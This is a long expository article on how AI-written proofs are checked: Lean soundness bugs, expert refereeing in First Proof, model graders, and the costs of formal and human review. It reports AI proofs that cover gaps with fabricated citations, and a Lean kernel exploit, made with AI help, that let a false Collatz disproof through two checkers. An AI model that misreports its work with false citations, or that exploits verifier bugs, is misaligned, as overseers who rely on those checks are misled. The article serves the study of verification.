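OpenAI used such a group for its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists have relied on it for decades without a rigorous construction in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its materials to five experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe co-wrote the 1993 proposal to label speculative mathematics. The written version of the proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

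The committee published its conclusions on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee relied on the computer to check that the formal proof was valid and concentrated on "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas and colleagues had explained in an earlier statement that this meant comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version agreed with the informal one.

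The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

Existence theorems are especially prone to this weakness. Suppose someone asks for a function f with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, hoping for an interesting one. The function that is always 0 satisfies the request. To get the intended object, we have to list enough properties to rule out the others, and only people who know the subject can judge when the list is long enough. The object in the earlier case was the right one, but the original theorem did not establish that, and checking the proof with more kernels would not have revealed the problem.

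The committee withheld OpenAI's materials from everyone else while it checked them, which caused considerable controversy. It still thinks a short, fixed delay is valuable, because it allows the proof to appear with an account of what it establishes. But it decided that the physics community should set such a policy, and on 25 November it released the remaining materials, labelled as unassessed.

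### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All these checks assume that the kernel works. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof.

The Collatz conjecture is about repeatedly applying a rule to a positive whole number. The rule replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number n with 3n + 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

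On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps, but it exploited a soundness bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug after reducing the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, which is much clearer evidence of a bug than a surprising theorem. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account that they released a fix within an hour.

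A week earlier, Lean's developers had released a fix for another such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that another could turn up at any time.

In the cases above, people looking for faults found and reported them. That is reassuring about the past, but AI systems now make it much easier to search for bugs, whether to fix them or exploit them. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns people who hope to use formal proof as an easy safety signal not to assume that formal code is free of sloppy work.

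### Independent and verified checkers

Independent checkers are a good defence against accidents. If an honest author's proof happens to trigger a bug in Lean's kernel, a checker written by other people is unlikely to have the same bug.

This reasoning has limits, because the false Collatz proof also got past nanoda, an independent checker. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda had a different bug from Lean's, and a single proof could exploit both. Someone who sets out to fool two checkers can look for a weakness in each, so the odds of both failing on the same proof by chance no longer matter. More checkers still help, because an attacker has to break each one, and Lean's developers have promised to invest in more.

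Chow recommends deciding in advance what kind of opponent a check has to withstand. The opponent could be a government with almost unlimited resources that wants people to trust its insecure cipher, or an AI model that is good at finding subtle bugs even if it has no bad intentions. A check that is adequate for an honest colleague's lemma may not be adequate for either.

A stronger defence is a checker with its own soundness proof, such as con-leche or con-ron. A soundness proof covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought to test. Even attempting such a proof can reveal bugs. In 2025, Mario Carneiro found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel while developing lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean.

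Another program had to check these soundness proofs, so a little circularity remains. A fault would now have to let through both a wrong soundness proof and a wrong theorem. Elliot Glazer suggested reducing the circularity by translating Lean proofs into Metamath, a proof assistant with a different and much simpler design, and checking them again there.

### What people still have to trust

A soundness proof also depends on axioms, because a logical system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Hales explains that mathematicians can translate a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with added axioms about very large sets. If those axioms contradicted each other, Lean could prove any statement, and fixing bugs in the software would not help. Few mathematicians worry about this, and a contradiction in ordinary set theory would threaten informal proofs just as much.

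The compiler, the processor and the tool that exports the proof can also fail. A soundness proof usually covers the checker as written, not the machine that runs it. Repeating the check on different computers and with different checkers is a good remedy, since a random hardware fault will not carry over from one computer to another.

Repeating the check with other checkers helps less with errors in the definitions, because every checker reads the same ones. Definitions can also change between library releases. Artificial Wasteland reports that the first formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the shorter version use different releases of Mathlib. The text of the main statement is identical in both, but Sutherland compared the two and found that some underlying definitions differ. He wrote that nobody on his side had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. It would be very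 surprising if the differences mattered for a function as well studied as zeta.

A result like that still requires a little trust, and hundreds of experts share the work of justifying it. A theorem from the August or October releases that rests on dozens of new definitions requires much more. Running a fifth kernel on such a proof would add very little assurance compared with a day's reading by a specialist who knows Lean, but Vechev told Cole that there are not enough of these specialists to check many of the new proofs.

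## How reliably people and models grade AI-written proofs

More than half of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code, so a person or a model has to read those manuscripts to check whether they are right. The best evidence on how experts judge such proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems but have not yet published their own solutions.

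The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. The organizers posted ten problems, let anyone try them for a week, and then released their own solutions. They did not grade the answers, so people argued about them on an online forum. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recall in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that one of the attempts OpenAI posted seemed likely to be correct until experts and other readers criticized it.

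### The second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Mathematicians supplied ten problems from ten areas, each with a human proof of at most 8 pages. Several public models had already tried the problems, for up to 30 minutes each, and solved none.

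Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and extend its own work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Momus from Princeton, and one from UCLA. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Server errors kept ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, which left 39 solutions to grade.

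The referees met at Harvard for two days. They saw each solution under an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so they did not know which system had written it. Two or three of them read each one and chose among four ratings:

- essentially flawless, with only stylistic complaints
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to fix
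- reject, for a strategy that is not clearly salvageable

The top two ratings counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, the organizers told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had fixed it. The error was minor if they would trust the fix without seeing it. The rule is sensible because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. A page of wrong but routine algebra can be a minor error, while a missing sentence can be a major one if nobody knows what it should say.

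The organizers also told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. They then turned the referees' recommendations into one verdict per solution:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
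| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and 7 of the 10 problems had at least one passing solution. Timeouts seem to have corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its score probably understates its ability. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports scores of "six or seven" for the best system and "four to five" for ChatGPT, because some answers fell near a threshold it calls "somewhat murky".

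A pass did not always mean a complete answer. Problem 3 concerns weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p. It asks for which p the total weight kept is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. For p = 0.4 and three equal weights, we need to keep at least two. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails. Nobody knows the full answer. The mathematicians who set the problem could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although it may hold up to 1/3.

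ProofCouncil proved that the inequality fails for most p above 1/3 and holds for certain fractions, and the referees passed this partial result. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both claimed to settle every p up to 1/3. Their proofs relied on two lemmas missing from the works they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's. A marking scheme that awarded most points for reaching a complete answer could have ranked these failed proofs above the sound partial one.

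A pass also did not mean that a journal would accept the paper. Three systems passed Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author who did this would probably be rejected immediately.

### Where the referees agreed

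The referees agreed with each other much more than the mathematicians who judged the calculus argument in 2013 did. According to the organizers' summaries, at least 21 of the 39 solutions each received the same rating from every referee who rated them.

The referees agreed even more about which solutions should fail. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) later turned the referee reports into a test for model graders. It excluded one error-filled system, apparently Momus, and kept only solutions that every referee had failed or every referee had called essentially flawless, which left 13 failures and 3 flawless proofs. The other three systems had received exactly 13 failing verdicts, so it seems that all of those were unanimous. The same systems had received five "essentially flawless" verdicts, of which only three were unanimous.

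The conditions made agreement easier than it would be for a new theorem. The referees worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, though they had to reach their own judgments. Each problem already had a short human proof, and in several reports the referees compared the AI's argument with it. Many of the failures were also blatant. Momus tried to prove the opposite of the right answer to Problem 1 and based its answer to Problem 10 on a made-up definition.

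The referees could all have missed the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. One of them called UCLA's solution to Problem 6 "essentially flawless" but also found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Somebody would have to formalize the 17 solutions that passed to learn how many were false acceptances.

### Careful on easy steps, thin on hard ones

Abouzaid and colleagues write that, across the referee reports, AI-written proofs tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. UCLA's solution to Problem 9, which passed, explains that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 is clear until the crucial step, where it gives a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cites important works unrelated to the claim.

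False citations often took the place of the missing step. For Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, so the rest of the proof followed easily. It cited the theorem as Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement.

The error in ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 was much harder to spot. The solution cited a real result that holds "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a negligible set of cases, but used it as if it held everywhere. This step was labelled the key point in the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled to find the mistake.

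This pattern makes the share of correct steps a poor way to grade a proof, because extra routine steps raise the score without helping to prove the theorem. It also suggests that a referee with an hour to read an AI-written proof should first look for the place where the detail suddenly drops, and then check that each cited theorem exists and establishes what the proof needs.

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, on a randomly forced heat equation, was among the successes. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. It used a different approach from the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

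### A wrong proof scores below a blank

In the second batch, a wrong proof and a blank page both counted as failures, so systems had no reason to admit that they couldn't solve a problem. The third batch, in October 2026, changed this. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), citing the organizers' full report, says the scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank, and a correctness score of 0.5 counted as solving the problem.

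Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a blank 0. A system with probability q of being correct has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for answering, which is positive only when q is above 1/2. A system with an accurate estimate of q should therefore leave the problem blank when q is below 1/2.

First Proof (2026) announced the main results on 14 October, and Jiang and colleagues give the scores for MerLean and Siege:

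| System | Models it used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself, queried directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege left the most problems blank. Three of its five answers were correct, compared with seven of ten for GPT-6 Astra, which attempted every problem. Siege's answers were therefore no more trustworthy, though five are too few to draw a firm conclusion. But Siege left the referees with only two wrong proofs, while every one of Humanize's submissions contained major errors.

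Using a harness did not always improve results. ProofCouncil solved more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, but MerLean, which also used Astra, solved fewer. Even ProofCouncil's proofs were often hard to read, and a third of its responses had a negative average score for exposition.

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This implies that ProofCouncil solved seven problems in June, but the June verdicts show six. The organizers may have counted Problem 6, which they thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved without the server errors.

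The batches should not be added together or read as a trend. The problems were different, and the maximum length of the human proofs rose from 5 pages to 8 and then 12. The first batch had no formal grades, the second used four categories, and the third used averages on a scale that rewarded giving no answer. With ten problems per batch, luck also matters a great deal. A system that solves 60% of such problems on average would get 5 or fewer right in 37% of batches and 7 or more in 38%. OpenAI's rise from 5 to 7 could therefore be chance, although its newer model is probably better.

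Changing the grader can also change the score. Jiang and colleagues report that their system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of the second batch. A model had accepted full proofs for nine of them, and the tenth was a partial answer to Problem 3. The nine include Problem 4, on which no system had made substantial progress in June. Ansatz may be that much better than the systems tested in June, but Jiang and colleagues warn that a model's acceptance is different from expert validation. Their 10 out of 10 therefore can't be compared with ProofCouncil's 6 out of 9.

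### How well models grade olympiad proofs

Researchers used to rely on human graders because models could hardly write proofs. In 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* had experts grade models' full solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and all but one model earned less than 5% of the marks. Models soon became much better at solving these problems, but their grading lagged behind. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

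Ospanov and colleagues tested model graders on 48 solutions to the six problems from the 2025 USA olympiad, the ones in which they had planted errors. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ.

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives mark i and the other gives mark j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that pair would occur by chance. A difference of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a difference of 1.

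Two human experts agreed at κ = 0.76. None of the 14 models tested on these solutions reached 0.70 agreement with the human marks, even when given the official solution and marking scheme. Some researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for automated marking in education. When the models saw only the problem and the attempt, the best reached 0.53. A reader of a new theorem usually has no official solution or marking scheme either.

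The models mostly erred by grading too leniently, which is the dangerous direction. Ospanov and colleagues give detailed results for four models. They had each model mark every solution 16 times and took its most common mark. With one standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5 gave marks that were on average 1.4 to 2.2 points too high out of 7, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's marks were on average 0.6 points too low. Repeating the grading made the marks steadier but did little to correct a model's leniency.

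Ospanov and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the grading procedure. They had a model write a defense of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge those defenses over several rounds, returning most often to the promising or uncertain ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its overmarking from 1.4 points to 0.3. DeepSeek, already the best of the four, improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs an official solution for comparison, so it cannot yet grade a proof of an open problem.

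Because people made these errors, the study does not show how well models find errors made by AI systems. A model might easily notice a deliberate error in an otherwise correct proof but still accept a confident reference to a theorem that does not exist.

### Restating a proof before checking it

Barkallah and colleagues tried to make proofs easier for a model to grade. Their method, pseudo-formalization, borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. It works as follows:

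1. A model rewrites the proof as small self-contained claims. Each one states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument that connects them.
2. The model checks each claim separately, taking for granted the earlier claims that it relies on.
3. The model goes through the complaints and decides which ones matter, given how strict the user wants it to be.
4. The whole check runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

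One of their examples is a flawed solution to an olympiad problem. It first shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this as if all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader can easily miss this change when the two steps are pages apart in a long proof. The rewrite put the earlier conclusion next to the argument that misuses it, and the model caught the error.

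As with translation into Lean, the model may fix a faulty step while restating it, without flagging the change. Barkallah and colleagues can have a model compare the two versions and correct any differences, but no kernel checks that comparison.

Their most relevant test used the 16 First Proof solutions mentioned above, in which the referees had found 24 distinct errors. A plain model grader found about 13 of the errors (54%), and pseudo-formalization found about 16 (66%), a difference of three errors. About three-quarters of the problems each method flagged matched an error the referees had reported.

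The test has other weaknesses. GPT-5.5 graded the proofs, extracted the list of errors from the referee reports, and decided whether each complaint raised in grading matched an error on that list. The systems that wrote the proofs also relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the grader may have missed the same kinds of errors they did. The set included only three correct proofs, too few to estimate how often either method rejects valid work.

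Repeating the check also helped less than it would have if the runs had missed errors independently. However many runs Barkallah and colleagues combined, the share of errors found never rose above 71%. If each run independently missed an error 34% of the time, two runs together would find 1 − 0.34² ≈ 88% of them. The runs evidently kept missing the same errors, perhaps partly because they all used the same rewritten proof. Extra runs also make it more likely that a valid proof will be rejected. If each run independently rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, at least one of eight runs will reject it 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% of the time.

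Barkallah and colleagues ran two larger tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. On 200 AI-written solutions to contest problems, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. The other test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. Both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs and raised several other complaints per paper, though some of those complaints may have been about real errors that the authors never announced. Scores on olympiad problems are therefore a poor guide to how well these graders would referee research papers.

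### One sign error, three papers

OpenAI's October release tested graders on problems that nobody had solved before. The company claimed full solutions to 63% of its 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, although some of the code in the release does not state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI released the manuscripts on 6 October and the next day withdrew the three affected by a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript.

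A referee who read only one of the two dependent papers could have checked every line and found nothing wrong. Pseudo-formalization would also miss the error if it treated cited results as given, because the error is in the first paper. Jiang and colleagues address this problem on their website for AI-assisted mathematics by recording which results depend on which. If a reviewing model finds an error in a lemma, the site also marks the theorems that use it, even when their own arguments have passed review.

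By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Even a complete count of errors in the release would not show how often the model's proofs are wrong, because OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems and the release omits whatever the model wrote about more than 3,600 of them.

### An objection to the wrong formula

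Graders can also reject valid work. An example comes from the audit by Sienicki and Sienicki, a small project that collected 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results. Some assessments cover a proof's lemmas or constants, while others cover mainly its structure or exposition. Sienicki and Sienicki report no confirmed error that affects a main result, but they don't claim that anyone fully checked all ten proofs, and three of the ten have only one assessment. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the results are correct.

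Reviewers of the same proof can reach different verdicts. Two people assessed the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which bounds the volume of certain convex shapes. Neither found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other asked for major ones because some analytic passages were too compressed to check. Under First Proof's rule, the second reviewer would need to see the missing details before passing the proof. Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to average the two verdicts and instead call the verification incomplete. This is more useful than a middling grade because the next reader can see which passages still need work.

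Two later papers support some of the August results without checking OpenAI's own arguments. OpenAI had proved that it is hard to approximate the closest vector problem to within a factor of n^(1/400), and a paper by Song has since raised this to nearly n^(1/8). If Song's proof is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker bound follows from it. Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, independently found a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. If it is valid, the conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's disputed groups are also counterexamples.

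The false alarm concerned a result about games that players repeat many times in parallel. An early assessment said that a lemma had a condition the wrong way round. The manuscript's condition was

(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the n − |D| rounds outside a set D. The bar in W̄ᵢ means "not", so the formula averages the probability of losing one of those rounds, given that the players win every round in D. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned losing into winning. If the players win each remaining round with probability 0.9, the average is 0.1 with the bar and 0.9 without it. For δ = 0.5, the condition is false as the manuscript states it and true as the software extracted it.

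The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which may have had a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Model graders may be especially prone to this mistake because many of them read papers as extracted text, and they could repeat it across hundreds of manuscripts. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend checking the original source before accepting any objection that depends on a sign, a bar, an index or an assumption.

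## What each standard costs in checking effort

Checking proofs takes computing and expert time, and a strict check also rejects some valid results. Computers do most of the checking under the formal standard, while experts do most of it under the human-checkable standard. Grading, the third standard, takes little effort, but people who later rely on a graded proof may have to deal with its errors.

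### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as Mathlib contains. This took about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write and companies charge for. The model was internal and has no list price, but at a hypothetical rate of $25 per million output tokens, the writing alone would have cost about $150,000.

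Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people spent very little time on the mathematics. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and usually checked each other's before trying to prove them, which avoided wasting computing on false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before any agent started proving it.

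The finished proof also had to be checked as a whole, because the platform that coordinated the agents had compiled each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were correct. Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as a single project, and ran two outside checkers. Repeating this requires powerful hardware, like the 96-core machine with 500 GB of memory that Buzzard borrowed. But each repeat takes only computer time, whereas every new referee of Wiles's 129-page proof would have to learn the argument.

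Most formalizations are far smaller. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes AI-written formalizations, 3,988 to 14,592 lines long, of results from two research papers on Erdős problems. Some projects need more human help. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a result in mathematical physics that took one mathematician ten days of guiding an AI system. Ordinary subscriptions can also be enough. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three of them to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

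### Searching for formal proofs

An AI system can also search directly for a formal proof of an open problem, so the cost of the search covers both finding the proof and checking it. In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

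Two later benchmarks used fixed budgets. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave newer models the same 492 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom had chosen as especially interesting and difficult. Their best results are in the last two rows:

| Search | Conjectures tried | Cost | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | A few hundred dollars per problem | 9 |
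| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 492 | About $10 per resolved conjecture | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS | 492 | At most $50 per conjecture | About 148 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, selected Erdős problems | 68 | At most $300 per conjecture | 2 (3%) |

The cost of each success includes the money spent on failures. If a system spends $300 on each of 353 problems and resolves 9, each success costs nearly $12,000. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra's two successes cost up to $10,200 each, while Opus 4.8's cost at most about $166 each. The failures add to the cost but take hardly any expert time, because a failed search leaves no finished proof to read.

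Prices are also falling. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran several models in the same simple program, which lets a model edit a Lean file until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many with a limit below $9. The program also settled 8 of 236 open targets. The longest successful attempt in any of their tests ran for 95 active hours.

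Experts still have to interpret the results. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements AlphaProof Nexus resolved belong to seven Erdős problems, only four of which it resolved unambiguously. One of the others asks about "density", which has several meanings, and the system settled the problem for two of them but not for a third. Moalla and colleagues' program also produced short disproofs of several badly worded statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis, and somebody had to recognize that the error was in the wording.

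### Waiting for definitions

A model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that this often happens because the argument relies on standard results missing from Mathlib. Proving those results in Lean can cost more than the argument itself. If the money runs out first, the model gets no credit under the formal standard, even though its argument is correct.

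People used to wait years for material missing from Mathlib. Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London is funded from October 2024 to September 2029, and in that time it aims only to reduce the theorem to deep results known by the late 1980s. The Claude agents built much of the missing material, such as modular curves and their Jacobians, during their 11-day run.

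Nobody had to check those new definitions by hand to trust the result. The final theorem is about whole numbers, and Anthropic's code also derives Mathlib's own statement of it, so a wrong intermediate definition could not have changed what the agents proved. The definitions used in a theorem's statement do need checking. By Xena's count, those for the classification of finite simple groups run to about 5,600 lines. If a specialist can check 100 lines an hour (an invented rate), checking them would take about 56 hours, several times as long as an ordinary referee report.

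New definitions save work for later projects only if other people can reuse them. Buzzard thinks AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". But Anthropic says that the Fermat code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept, and many of its theorems cover only the special cases the proof needed. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the code, it estimated that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another file. The next project may therefore have to redo some of this work.

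A strict formal rule would meanwhile hold up the 432 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release that came without Lean code, including the valid ones.

### Reviews needed per valid proof

Under the human-checkable standard, the main cost is the time experts spend on invalid proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for this cost when a model filters the proofs first. It uses three quantities:

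- p is the share of candidate proofs that are valid.
- TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid proofs that the filter removes.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid proofs that the filter removes by mistake.

Out of N candidates, pN are valid, and pN(1 − FNR) of these get through the filter. Another (1 − p)N are invalid, and (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) of these get through. Experts review everything that gets through. If we divide the total by the number of valid proofs among them, N cancels, and the number of reviews per valid proof found is

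1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

The 1 is the review of the valid proof itself, and the rest is time spent on invalid ones.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs and 20 are valid, so p = 0.02. Without a filter, experts review all 1,000, or 50 for each valid proof. A filter with FNR = 0.05 rejects one valid proof and passes 19. If its TNR is 0.6, it also passes 392 invalid proofs, so experts need about 22 reviews (411/19) for each valid proof. If its TNR is 0.9, only 98 invalid proofs pass, and the figure falls to about 6.

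If each review takes nine hours, the middle of the range Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave, the reviewing time per valid proof would fall from 450 hours to about 195 or 55. The real saving is probably smaller, because a filter is likely to remove the blatantly wrong proofs first. An expert can dismiss those in minutes, and the proofs that remain would be the ones whose errors are hard to find.

A filter can also keep the number of reviews low while discarding many valid proofs. If it removes 99% of the invalid proofs but also half of the valid ones, experts need only about 2 reviews per remaining valid proof, but 10 of the 20 valid proofs are lost. Nie and colleagues therefore first limit the share of valid proofs the filter rejects (FNR), then try to maximize the share of invalid proofs it rejects (TNR). They call this one-sided verification.

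Filtering helps most when valid proofs are rare. If half the candidates are valid, experts need 2 reviews per valid proof without a filter, and the better filter reduces this to about 1.1. In First Proof's second batch, 17 of 39 solutions passed. If all 30 referees worked for both days, they spent 60 days of expert time in total, or about 3.5 days per passing solution. Adamczewski and Bloom note that organizers have to repeat this effort for every new AI system, whereas a benchmark with formal proofs can reuse the same checker.

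### Proposing errors, then testing them

Nie and colleagues built a filter called OSVerify on the idea that checking a suspected error is easier than finding one. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the proof in two and, if the parts are long enough, splits each half again.
2. A model looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part. It sees the full text every time, so it doesn't lose the context.
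3. A model examines each suspected error 16 times, and each time decides whether it is substantial, minor or not an error at all.
4. The filter rejects the proof if enough of the 16 verdicts on any one error are "substantial".

If more verdicts are needed to reject a proof, the filter keeps more valid proofs but also lets more invalid ones through.

They tested OSVerify on contest solutions and on solutions to First Proof's research problems. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve. For comparison, they had the same model judge each whole proof 16 times and rejected it if enough of the verdicts were negative. The table shows the share of invalid proofs removed by the model gpt-oss-120b when the filter could lose at most 5% of the valid ones:

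| Test set | Repeated whole-proof verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam contest problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, recent contest problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Averaged over the three sets, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs to review than the repeated verdicts did. The reduction grew to 57% after extra training for the model that tests suspected errors.

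With the trained filter and p = 0.02, finding each valid proof would take about 6 reviews on Putnam problems and about 20 on research problems. The worked example with a TNR of 0.9 is therefore realistic for contest mathematics, while the one with a TNR of 0.6 is closer to what this filter achieves on research.

The research test included only 35 valid proofs, so the filter could wrongly reject only one within the 5% limit. Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection cutoff using the same proofs they scored the filter on, which tends to inflate the result. In a fairer test on Putnam problems, they set the cutoff using 100 other valid solutions. The untrained version then removed 45 of 58 invalid proofs and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones, so the method does not depend on that advantage.

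A stricter approach is to reject a proof as soon as any one of several reviews finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recommend versions of this in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* and argue that models rarely reject a valid proof without good reason. But when Nie and colleagues applied the simplest version to the First Proof solutions, with 16 reviews per proof, it rejected more than 10% of the valid ones with both models tested. This approach may suit a developer who can easily generate more proofs, but is a poor choice when valid proofs are rare.

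### Which errors count?

p, TNR and FNR depend on which proofs we call valid, and Nie and colleagues use two definitions. They tell their error-finding model that a gap is serious if the rest of the proof depends on that step and a competent reader could not fill the gap with standard methods. In the Hard2Verify set, however, a solution is valid only if every step is correct. A proof with one wrong but easily repaired step could pass under the first definition but would fail under the second.

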